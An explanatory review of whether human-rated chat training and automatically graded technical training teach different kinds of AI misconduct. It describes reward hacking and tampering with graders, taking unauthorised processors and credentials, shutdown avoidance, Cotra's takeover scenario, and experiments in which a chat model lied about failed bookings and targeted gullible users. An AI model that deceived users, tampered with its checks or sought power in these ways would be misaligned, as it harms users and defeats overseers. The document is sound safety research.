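# Social influence and technical resource acquisition as risks of different AI training tasks

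## The two kinds of training and the claim about them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, use it late in training, after a model has learned to continue text and imitate good answers. They apply it to many kinds of task, including open-ended conversation, where the score comes from people's opinions of the reply, and technical work such as fixing software, where a program usually calculates the score.

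One view in AI safety is that training on people's approval mainly teaches a model to flatter and manipulate, while training against automatic checks mainly teaches it to tamper with the checks and to take computing power, credentials or access that nobody gave it. If so, a developer who replaced some conversational training with narrowly defined technical tasks would reduce the first risk but increase the second. Theorists expect this split chiefly because people and programs have different weaknesses. But the view combines several claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

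### How a score changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that had made the model too eager to please, describes how the company trains its models. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

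GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, has the model make several attempts at one task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes using 16 attempts per task. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass a test and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so before any rescaling, each passing attempt counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. Training then shifts the model toward whatever the four passing attempts did, whether they passed through good engineering or a trick.

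### Where the score comes from

In human-rated chat training, the model practises open-ended conversation and the reward comes from people's ratings. Because people can't read millions of attempts, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ordinary users can also supply ratings. OpenAI's 2025 update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

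In automatically graded technical training, a program assigns the reward. It runs a test suite, compares a number with the known answer, or times the code, and the reward is often 1 or 0. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a different difficulty for each method. Human ratings are noisy and raters disagree, so the trainer has to estimate a hidden quantity from unreliable samples. A program's scores are less noisy, but successes may be rare, and the model must search a huge space of answers to find one that scores. The review treats the methods as complementary, since a program captures only a narrow notion of quality and subjective tasks still need human judgement.

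*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, favors programs more strongly, because a checker returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the model under training can exploit. This comparison is fair but incomplete. A test suite also has flaws wherever its author failed to foresee a shortcut, and an agent that can edit files may be able to change the tests themselves.

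Many current systems use graders that fall somewhere between people and programs. An AI judge, for example, runs automatically like a test suite, but confident prose may sway it as it sways a person. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics as a further source of reward, where an AI judge applies explicit criteria to an answer and the marks are combined into one score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric marks with an overall mark and checks by code, on about 13,000 prompts that include writing and decision support. *RLBFF* (2025) extracts yes-or-no principles from human feedback and trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies them.

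The training mix is the share of each task type in a model's reinforcement learning, and it varies widely between developers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only tasks that a program could check, with no reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a run that combined both kinds of task, so that every training step mixed binary scores from a program with graded scores from a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a single stage that covers terminal use, software engineering, office work, search, mathematics, safety and chat, all under the heading of verifiable reward. That heading evidently does not specify how the chat tasks were scored.

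The tasks in these mixes vary in subject, grader and affordances, which are the actions a model can take in a given setting. A chat task often lets the model only send text, while a coding task lets it run code, edit files and sometimes use the internet. A model that can only send text cannot copy a password off a server, whatever its training has taught it, so the absence of such behavior in chat is no evidence of what the model would do with a terminal.

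### A business plan and two processors

Two hypothetical examples help define the remaining terms. In the first, a user shows a chat assistant her plan to put her savings into a café and asks whether it is any good. The plan is bad because the rent alone would use up the likely revenue. In the second, a company asks a coding agent to make a program run faster on two of a machine's sixteen processors. The other fourteen are assigned to other people's jobs.

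The processor job is a scoped task if the company states the goal (a shorter running time), the permissions (two processors, one folder) and when to stop (after an hour). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, includes a similar requirement called "scope of autonomy". A scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money, data or access it may use, and when it must pause for approval. Every scope also includes a shutdown timer. This describes the October 2025 edition; OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Scope is separate from grading. A person could grade the finished program, and the café assistant could also have a narrow task, such as checking only the rent figures.

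Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose an agent is trained to speed up a program, and the trainers time the program on one known input. The agent can store the correct output for that input and print it immediately, without making the underlying computation faster. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, includes a similar case in which a model that should write an algorithm for grouping documents hard-codes the expected groups instead. The resulting code is worthless and misleads anyone who relies on it, but the hack is harmless in the limited sense that the agent has not gained control over anything.

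Tampering is reward hacking that alters the grader, its inputs or its records. For example, the agent might rewrite the timer so that it always reports two seconds. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) follows Everitt and colleagues in separating interference with the reward function from interference with the information that goes into it. Published categories differ somewhat. *RH-Detect* classes test modification and timing manipulation as "evaluation gaming", and reserves "reward tampering" for changes to the mechanism that computes the score. Tampering rates from two studies may therefore cover different behaviour.

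Taking a third processor is another matter again. The program really does run faster and the timer reports this honestly, but the agent has used something it had no permission to use. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, draws the same line between excess resource use, which can raise real output, and altering the measurement, which can raise the score without any progress. Shen also gives the conflict an exact form. Let T be all the courses of action that an agent can carry out in a task, let C be those within T that respect its instructions and permissions, and let V be the reward. Some course of action in C completes the task, and yet

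highest V inside C < highest V in T outside C.

Suppose the company offered two processors, and the best version that uses only those takes 50 seconds, while a version that uses sixteen takes 9. If faster runs earn more reward, the inequality holds, and perfectly accurate scoring gives the violation a higher reward. The same run would have been fine if the company had offered all sixteen processors.

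Power-seeking is gaining or keeping means of control beyond what the task and its permissions allow. Technical resource acquisition is power-seeking through machines, by taking computing power, credentials, access or money without permission. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. Processors and passwords fit that description, unlike a stored answer to a speed test, which helps only with that test. Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because a system's existing power limits the harm an ordinary malfunction can do, while a power-seeking system works against the people trying to stop it.

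Technical resource acquisition varies in degree. An agent that takes a third processor for ten minutes uses more than the task requires, while one that saves a login it can use next week keeps its access after the task ends. Tampering can also affect just one task or extend to later ones. Rewriting a timer in a throwaway copy improves a single score, but changing the company's shared grading service gives the agent some control over later jobs.

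The café assistant can also take a shortcut, by telling the user that her plan is inspired. This is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. It is also reward hacking if the trainers wanted honest advice but the raters rewarded praise. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, classes answers that match a user's preferred outcome as reward hacking. Sycophancy can also go beyond compliments. OpenAI reported that its 2025 update led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions as well. Sycophancy can do serious harm, and this user may lose her savings, but the assistant has gained no power over her.

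Social influence is power-seeking that works through people, by flattery, deception, pressure or manipulation. The assistant would be doing this if it used the user's good mood to get her bank login, or frightened her away from an accountant so that she kept depending on its advice. Flattery can be the tool in such cases, but they are power-seeking because the assistant gains control. Fourie reports a broader usage, which treats sycophancy as a type of deception and deception as a type of manipulation. Under that usage, every insincere compliment is manipulation, and a count of compliments could be mistaken for a count of attempts to gain control.

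The label depends on how an agent gets something, regardless of what it gets. For example, an agent that persuades an engineer to hand over a password is using social influence, even though the password is a technical resource.

Two further terms describe misconduct that can occur in both chat and code. Apparent-success-seeking is a general tendency to make a task look well done, even when this conflicts with doing it well. Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay based mostly on his own use of two Claude models. The café assistant would show this tendency by writing a polished analysis that leaves out the rent, and the coding agent would show it by reporting a speed-up without mentioning that the program now crashes on some inputs. Greenblatt calls the diagnosis speculative and does not think the tendency amounts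 to a coherent hidden goal. It matters to the debate because a single tendency would explain misconduct in both settings.

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of misconduct. For example, an agent that learned only to cheat on speed tests might then deceive people who ask it for business advice.

### Specialization, containment and substitution

Specialization is the claim that the two kinds of training teach different forms of misconduct, with human-rated chat training teaching social influence and automatically graded technical training teaching tampering and technical resource acquisition. To test this cleanly, researchers could train two copies of one model, each on one kind of task, and then put both copies in the situation with the café owner and the one with the sixteen processors. Specialization would be wrong if the two copies manipulated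 the user equally often and took spare processors equally often.

Weaker results would also undermine the claim. If the chat-trained copy only flatters and the code-trained copy only hard-codes answers, the two kinds of training would teach different hacks, but the results would not show that either teaches power-seeking. If coding work under human graders produced flattering reports about bad code, the division would come from the grader rather than the technical subject matter.

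Containment is the claim that misconduct stays in the domain where the model learned it. Emergent misalignment that spread from code to conversation, or the reverse, would be evidence against containment if a comparison copy trained on the same tasks, but with no opportunity to cheat, stayed honest. Finding no spread is harder to interpret, because the second setting could have given the model no chance to commit the other kind of misconduct. Containment can also fail while specialization holds. For example, a model might learn only tampering from code, and that habit might later lead it to deceive in conversation.

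Substitution is the claim that changing the training mix moves risk from one form to the other and leaves the total about the same. This is the claim with practical consequences, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Even if each kind of training teaches a separate form of misconduct and neither form spreads, the decrease in one risk may not equal the increase in the other. An experiment would refute substitution if changing the mix, with the amount of training held fixed, clearly raised or lowered total risk.

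Measuring total risk, though, requires a common scale for different kinds of harm. Suppose a shift toward technical work cuts manipulative acts from 4 to 2 per thousand tasks and raises unauthorized takings of resources from 1 to 2. If one taking does twice the harm of one manipulative act, the total is 6 units both before and after, as substitution predicts. If the two are equally harmful, the total falls from 5 to 4. If a taking is five times as harmful, the total rises from 9 to 12. Rates of misconduct alone therefore cannot show whether total risk has changed.

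Shifting training toward scoped technical work changes both the subject of the tasks and their scope. If total risk fell, the cause might be the stated permissions and the fixed end, which a developer could also give to conversational tasks. Separating the two effects would require comparing scoped technical tasks with technical tasks that have no such limits.

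## The theoretical arguments for and against the division

The case for specialization is based on how scores are physically produced. A rater reads a reply and presses a button, or a test suite runs on a computer and writes a number to a file. An agent that can influence any step in this process can raise its score without doing the task better. It could flatter a rater or edit a test suite's files, but neither method works on the other kind of scorer, so training under each should reward a different kind of misconduct.

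### From the score to the ways of raising it

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define an agent's instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that in turn increases the reward it observes. To find such events, they draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows that leads from the agent's action, through the state of the world, to the reward.

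The café assistant affects its score through a human rater's opinion of its reply. The agent that speeds up a program affects its score through commands that act on files, running processes and a timer. Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that raised the score more frequent, whichever of these steps it affected. The assistant could therefore learn to give praise, sound falsely confident or omit bad news, while the agent could learn to return a stored answer, delete a test or rewrite the timer. According to this argument, enough training gives the assistant practice at influencing people and the agent practice at manipulating computer systems.

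A possible example of the first kind predates chat assistants. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to show people useful content, they already tamper with their reward.

Their main worked example contains a person and a machine at once. An agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it earns

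a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so they intend a = 1 and b = −1, but the values start reversed by mistake. If the agent passes over the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares flip a or b when the agent stands on them. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. The agent earns 1 per step if it visits the user and then delivers the diamond, and 2 if it avoids the user and delivers the rocks. Its best plan, which earns 3, is to flip a to 1, avoid the user and deliver all three objects.

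In that plan, the agent evades the user and alters a machine, both because of the same incentive. Without the flipping squares, it would only evade the user, and without the user, it would only alter the machine. How the agent misbehaves therefore depends on what it can reach. This fits specialization as long as models can act only on people in chat training and only on machines in technical training. But it also suggests that the same model would use different methods in a different environment.

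Everitt and colleagues caution that a missing path in their diagrams rules out an incentive, but an existing path shows only that one thing could affect another. The incentives also matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them. The diagrams therefore show where a system might gain from misconduct, but not that training will produce it.

The argument also covers less of the technical side than it first appears to. Taking a third processor would raise the score just as much if a person with a stopwatch did the timing, because the processor is not part of the grader. Conversely, a program that scores a sales agent by revenue gives the agent a reason to frighten customers, because revenue depends on what they do. The type of grader can therefore be used to predict how a model tampers with the grading, but what the model might gain control of depends on the task, particularly on whose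 cooperation or which resources would help complete it.

In the usual method of conversational training, a reward model scores most replies, so the model being trained can influence those scores but not a human rater. Flattery scores well because the reward model has learned that raters like it, but so does any odd string of text that the reward model happens to overrate. The model can influence raters when the developer asks them to rate its new replies and updates the reward model with the results. Everitt and colleagues call interference with such updates feedback tampering. Chat training may well teach habits that work on people, since the reward model imitates human preferences, but for most of its training the model learns from the reward model's scores rather than from people's direct responses.

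Developers can also block an agent's route to tampering. For example, an agent in a sealed container cannot edit tests that run on another machine after it has finished. Everitt and colleagues propose a deeper change, to how an agent evaluates its plans. In one design, the agent judges every future outcome by its current reward function, so rewriting the function earns nothing by itself. But if the agent considers how a new function would change its later behaviour, it protects the current one, and in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it ignores this effect, it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the flipping squares.

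Another of their designs treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user really wants. This agent has no reason to corrupt the evidence, but it has a reason to gather more, and they note that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Whether an agent has an incentive to influence people therefore depends on its design as well as its grader. Ordinary GRPO training has no safeguard of this kind.

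### One model in two settings

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, follows an imaginary model, Alex, as its surroundings change. A company trains Alex on mathematics, games, software, questions from people and business advice. Some scores come from people's judgements and others from automatic measures, such as the result of a game or the efficiency of a program. A single score can combine the two, because people may defer to an automatic measure, as a manager may judge an employee by sales figures.

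During training, Alex runs on the company's own servers without internet access, and people keep close control. Cotra expects the rewarded misconduct in this period to be mostly social. Alex gets more reward by agreeing with raters' mistaken beliefs than by correcting them, and more by seeming thoughtful and hardworking than by reporting plainly what it did. It can also gain reward by choosing quick fixes that cause problems later, because people tend to underrate those problems. With more thoughtful raters, she argues, the incentive would shift toward whatever they still miss.

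The company then connects many copies of Alex to the outside world and sets them to work on research. The copies work too fast for people to follow, so people can reward only broad outcomes such as profits. The copies can now gain reward through misconduct that was previously out of reach, such as changing records, threatening the people who assign rewards, or breaking into the computer that stores the rewards and overwriting them. Their method would depend on what Alex had learned to pursue. If it pursued a number in a data centre, seizing the data centre would work. If it pursued the number that certain people type in, coercing those people would work. If it pursued those people's good opinion, invented reports might be enough.

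If this account is right, containment fails because Alex uses the same strategy outside the laboratory as inside it. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". Alex does whatever earns the most reward, and is honest only when honesty earns as much as the alternatives. It switches from social to technical methods because it has new opportunities, without any change in what it learned in training.

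The scenario depends, though, on training having produced a general strategy. A model might instead learn separate habits, such as praising essays and hard-coding answers, neither of which would lead it to seize a data centre. Cotra also assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training scales far enough to automate research, and that the company takes only basic precautions. She calls the scenario simplified and expects real development to be slower and to divide work among more specialised models.

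In a footnote, she writes that many researchers agree that fully automated rewards carry a high risk but are mostly optimistic about human feedback. She accepts that including human feedback is better than relying on automated rewards alone, but still considers its default form highly dangerous. Her ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing the grader leaves total risk the same, though it is a judgement she doesn't support with measurements.

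### What the power-seeking theorems add

A separate body of theory concerns which goals make power useful, leaving the grader aside. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments an agent with perfect foresight would keep its options open under most reward functions. These include many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, since an agent that no longer runs has no options left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are far from perfect. It requires only that the agent's decision-making be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can change its choice, and that more such changes lead toward the option-preserving action than away from it.

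These theorems are based on counting possible goals, but training makes some goals more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore ask whether the incentive persists after training. They use the term "training-compatible goals" for the many goals that are consistent with how an agent behaved in the situations it met during training. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore fitted the training equally well. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

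Their proof puts a trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down permanently and the others keep it running. Suppose some training-compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. That goal must assign a high reward to being shut down. Now swap this reward with the reward of some state that the agent could visit again and again. The altered goal still fits the training, because neither state came up there, but the agent now does better by staying on and collecting the high reward repeatedly. If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is then at least

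n / (n + 1),

leaving aside goals with no preference. With one such state the share is a half, and with nine it is 90%.

The number n depends on how much the agent discounts the future. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A state counts toward n only if the agent's discounted visits to it can add up to more than one. If the agent reaches a state five steps later than it could have shut down, and then never leaves, the discounted visits add up to γ⁵/(1 − γ), which is about 0.56 if γ is 0.7 and about 5.9 if γ is 0.9. So an agent that gives more weight to the distant future has more reasons to stay on.

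The proof applies regardless of who graded the training or whether the tasks were conversations or code. If its assumptions hold, chat-trained and code-trained copies of a model would both tend to avoid shutdown. The first might persuade an operator to leave it running and the second might disable a script, but the theorem covers both equally, so it doesn't support specialization. If anything, it suggests a common tendency that takes different forms in different circumstances and grows as the agent takes a longer period into account.

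Krakovna and Kramar make strong assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it met in training. They also assume a high discount factor, no negative rewards, and a finite number of states and actions. The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept for a language model, because the model learns from a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose nine out of ten compatible goals would lead the agent to avoid shutdown, but training has a 95% chance of producing the tenth. The agent would then avoid shutdown only 5% of the time.

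The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the power-seeking theorems for showing less than the case for catastrophic AI risk requires. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly agrees. It argues that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power helps with a wide range of goals, and that such results are more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A coding agent with the chance to take a third processor is far from that situation, so the theorems are little help in predicting what it will do.

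### Four differences in one comparison

Ordinary chat training and ordinary technical training differ in at least four ways, each of which could produce the expected division by itself. One is the length of an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final score.

| Variable | Usual chat training | Usual technical training | A task that breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
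| Grader | People, or a network that predicts their ratings | A program such as a test suite | A person rates a software fix |
| Subject | People's questions, plans and feelings | Code, mathematics and machines | A program scores a negotiation by the final price |
| Affordances | Sending text | Running code, editing files, sometimes using the internet | A chat assistant can send email and make payments |
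| Episode length | Often a single reply | Often many steps | A conversation goes on for weeks |

The grader determines which errors go unpunished. If a person rates a software fix after reading the agent's summary, the agent can be rewarded for a misleading summary, but not if the fix is graded by a test suite that checks only the code. What the model practises depends on the subject of the task, so a model that negotiates learns what makes people concede, even if a program records the final price and assigns the reward.

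The actions available to a model affect both what it learns in training and how it behaves in a test. GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that occurs among the model's attempts, so a model that never has access to a spare processor in training gets no direct reward for taking one. A careless experiment could also find the division between two identical models by testing them with different tools. If one copy has a chat window and the other has a terminal, only the second can take a processor, so a count of incidents would make it look more acquisitive.

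A setting may also allow actions that its designers didn't intend. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. An agent in that game can only press buttons, but a capable one could use the bug to set its own score. Similarly, a chat model whose replies pass into other software may have technical affordances that nobody listed.

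Whether an agent benefits from gaining power depends on how long its task lasts. Suppose an agent does one unit of work per step, and that acquiring a second server takes 10 steps and then doubles its speed. In a task of T steps, it completes T units without the server and 2(T − 10) units with it, so acquiring the server increases its output only if T is more than 20. In a 12-step task the agent would finish 4 units instead of 12, but in a 100-step task it would finish 180 instead of 100. The same reasoning applies to a person's trust, which takes time to win and is useful later. If technical agents acquire resources more than chat models exploit people, the cause might simply be that their tasks last longer.

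The four variables, with two settings each, give sixteen possible kinds of training. Comparing ordinary chat training with ordinary technical training covers only two of them, and those two differ in all four variables. To find the effect of the grader, a researcher has to hold the subject, the affordances and the episode length fixed.

### Keeping AI on technical subjects

In an older proposal, *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urge safety researchers to work more on AI that does not model people. They use "human model" mainly for a system's learned picture of what people approve of, but also for imitations of other aspects of human thought.

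One reason Kumar and Garrabrant give is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably if the system doesn't know about them. In their example, an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before building it. If the system knows about transport but not about the engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what engineers approve of, its design may be better at winning their approval than at serving the city. Kumar and Garrabrant say the inspection is then no longer an independent audit, and compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

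To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose one design in ten is good, and the engineers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the system learns enough about the engineers to get 60% of its bad designs approved, the share of approved designs that are good falls to about 14%, even though the engineers are as skilled as before.

Complete independence from people is impossible, though. A transport network has to suit its users, so a system that knew nothing about people could hardly design one. If engineers reject and repair each version until one passes, this process also selects for designs that fool the engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant discuss this selection effect and consider it weaker than the effect of training, because it acts only between versions while training acts constantly.

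Their other main reason is that modelling people is close to manipulating them. A system that can predict how someone will respond to a message has most of what it needs to choose a message that produces a desired response. A small error in its design or training might then turn modelling into manipulation.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, developed a related proposal called STEM AI, named for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields, and would use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not representing anything outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. A model with little information about people would be much less able to deceive them. The proposal restricts everything the model is trained on, which goes far beyond changing the training mix.

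Garrabrant later debated the idea with Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, and put more weight on inspecting what a model is thinking about. He thought people might, with effort, learn to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model thinking about people in order to help them from one doing so in order to manipulate them. On this view, keeping to technical subjects makes misconduct easier to detect, whether or not it makes misconduct rarer.

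Shah agreed that some tasks encourage a system to model people more than others, and he favoured steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he thought the task mattered far more than the source of the feedback. A system trained on physics under human supervision would still mostly learn physics. By the same reasoning, a marketing system would have to learn about people even if a program did all the grading.

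Garrabrant persuaded him to qualify this. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on how the system reached its results carries information about the people who give it. Shah guessed, using figures he admitted were made up, that such feedback might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but a marketing system's by only 1%. The grader's effect may therefore depend on the subject, and an experiment on marketing tasks alone could miss it.

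The main objection to avoiding human models is that oversight requires them. When people supervise how a system reasons, the system learns about people in order to satisfy them, and without such supervision its reasoning may become strange and hard to correct. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, and that nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without some model of the person who made it. In the processor job, the company would have to list every resource the agent must not touch. An agent that understood why the other fourteen processors matter to their users could work out much of that list itself.

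Shah also doubted that focusing a very capable system on a technical subject would keep it from learning about people. If the system had its own goals, it might have reason to acquire more resources, and then to learn about the world that contains them, including its people. He therefore considered a STEM system the safer choice when it is somewhat smarter than humans, but the much more frightening one when it is far smarter. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever either. He hoped they might help people reach a safer position, but admitted that he had no detailed plan for doing so.

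A coding agent built on a current language model has already learned a great deal about people before its reinforcement learning on coding tasks begins. Cotra points out that predicting many kinds of text very accurately pushes a model to learn general principles, including "intuitive psychology". Kumar and Garrabrant likewise expect a system that learns from human text and video to be much more likely to model people than one that learns in a computer-generated world. Replacing conversations with coding tasks in reinforcement learning gives the model less practice in using its knowledge of people but does not remove that knowledge. Even a model trained only on technical problems would learn something about people, because the choice and wording of the problems reveal what the people who wrote them know and care about.

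Changing the training mix therefore does not provide the benefits claimed for these proposals. A coding agent can still guess what its reviewers will overlook, so their approval is not an independent audit. At most, the change could make the agent less inclined to exploit what it knows.

### Power as an end in itself

Hubinger has since made an argument that depends on whether a task rewards the pursuit of power. It starts from a well-known account of how an AI system might come to deceive its developers. In this account, the model picks up a somewhat random goal early in training, then behaves well to prevent further training from changing that goal. Its good behaviour, and any power it later seeks, are instrumental to that goal.

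Hubinger is less worried about this than he once was, because models seem fairly benign right after pretraining, and a goal that became fixed early would probably be benign too. He is relatively more worried about late training, when a model may face tasks in which taking control is a good way to score well. His example is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. A model could learn to seek power there only as a means to success, which is instrumental power-seeking, or it could come to value power for its own sake, which he calls terminal power-seeking. He describes his new view as a change of emphasis and says he may still be more concerned about instrumental power-seeking overall.

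The argument applies to any task that rewards control, whoever grades it. A chat assistant rewarded for keeping users subscribed for a year could learn to value control over them. A coding agent whose only job was to repair one function, in an environment where extra access earned no reward, would have little opportunity to learn anything similar. If Hubinger is right, whether a task allows and rewards control matters more than whether it involves conversation or code.

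Critics have questioned the contrast between a benign early stage and a dangerous late one. Goals that look harmless in a weak model might have alarming implications once a stronger model reasons them through, and the stronger model could realize at any time that power would help it achieve almost any goal. Later training could also distort a benign goal before the model is skilled enough to protect it, and the model would then seek power as a means to a worse goal.

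A further reply distinguishes two meanings of "terminal power-seeking". A model might value power within the current episode, because such power has tended to raise its score, or it might value power that lasts beyond the episode. Suppose the agent in the processor job takes a third processor. If it does this only when a faster program scores higher, its power-seeking is instrumental. If it takes the processor even when speed doesn't affect the score, and gives up its access without resistance when the job ends, it values power within the episode. If it accepts a lower score on this job to save a login for next week, it is pursuing something that lasts beyond the episode.

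Only the prospect of lasting power gives a model a strategic reason to behave well in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a model with broad misaligned goals would follow people's preferences as long as it expected a penalty for doing otherwise, and how the reward for this good behaviour would reinforce those goals. After deployment, the model would seek power more directly. Cotra adds that penalties for failed attempts to gain power may teach such a model to wait for a better opportunity rather than to be honest.

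A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing by waiting for a later one. If it grabs resources at all, it should do so where that helps immediately, which gives developers a better chance of seeing it during training. The habit of grabbing resources could still grow into a desire for lasting power, depending on how training goes. Longer episodes would make it harder to tell a model with that desire from one that cares only about the current episode, since an agent whose task runs for a month has reason to hide and save passwords for most of that month, even if it cares about nothing afterward.

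## Experiments that reward a user's approval

Rewarding a model for its users' approval teaches it to flatter, lie and manipulate, at least when other language models play the users. Researchers simulate the users because repeatedly training a chatbot on real people who are deciding whether to relapse into drug use would be expensive and ethically doubtful. They can use a simulation to find out what a model learns from a known reward, but not how often real users would give that reward.

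### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They put it in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and gives high ratings to replies that support the harmful behaviour.
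- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political-questions, a user asks for the model's opinion and rewards agreement.

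Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated about 130,000 opening situations, enough that none was repeated during training. The model being trained therefore could not succeed by memorizing replies.

A language model simulated each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both groups. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and so suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that chat companies get for free.

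At the start, the model behaved well except in some of its action-advice replies and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. When a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained model called it a great idea. In booking-assistance, it announced reservations that didn't exist, cast doubt on whether the user wanted the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed. In action-advice, it left out the dangers of what the user was considering, and many more users went ahead. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 also became much more harmful under the same training, so the result isn't limited to one model.

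Deceptive habits learned in one kind of conversation sometimes carried over to another. The model trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating in booking-assistance was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. But the model trained on bookings did no better than the original with therapy-talk users.

### Two users in a hundred

In these first runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. So they divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" users, who reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and others who reward good advice. The model could read notes on each user, which described gameable users as easily convinced by the chatbot and the others as independent.

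Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the rest properly. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both sent the same message and differed only in the character traits in the notes. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing his anger and offered to help him find its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

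A model can raise its average rating by targeting gameable users. The original model averaged 4.3 with gameable users and 6.8 with the others, while a model trained only on gameable users averaged 8.6 with them but 1.4 with the others. If 2% of users were gameable, a model that encouraged everyone would therefore average about 1.6, and the original model about 6.7. A model that encouraged only the gameable users and treated the rest as the original did would average slightly more, about 6.8. This gain is tiny, but it exists however rare gameable users are, provided that the model can recognize them.

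The model can learn to recognize gameable users without a label such as "gullible". In further runs, where half of the users were gameable, the researchers replaced the revealing traits with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. It made more mistakes when the only clues were subtle differences in the opening message, or the user's reply to the model's first answer. In those conditions, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were about 20% of its conversations with the others.

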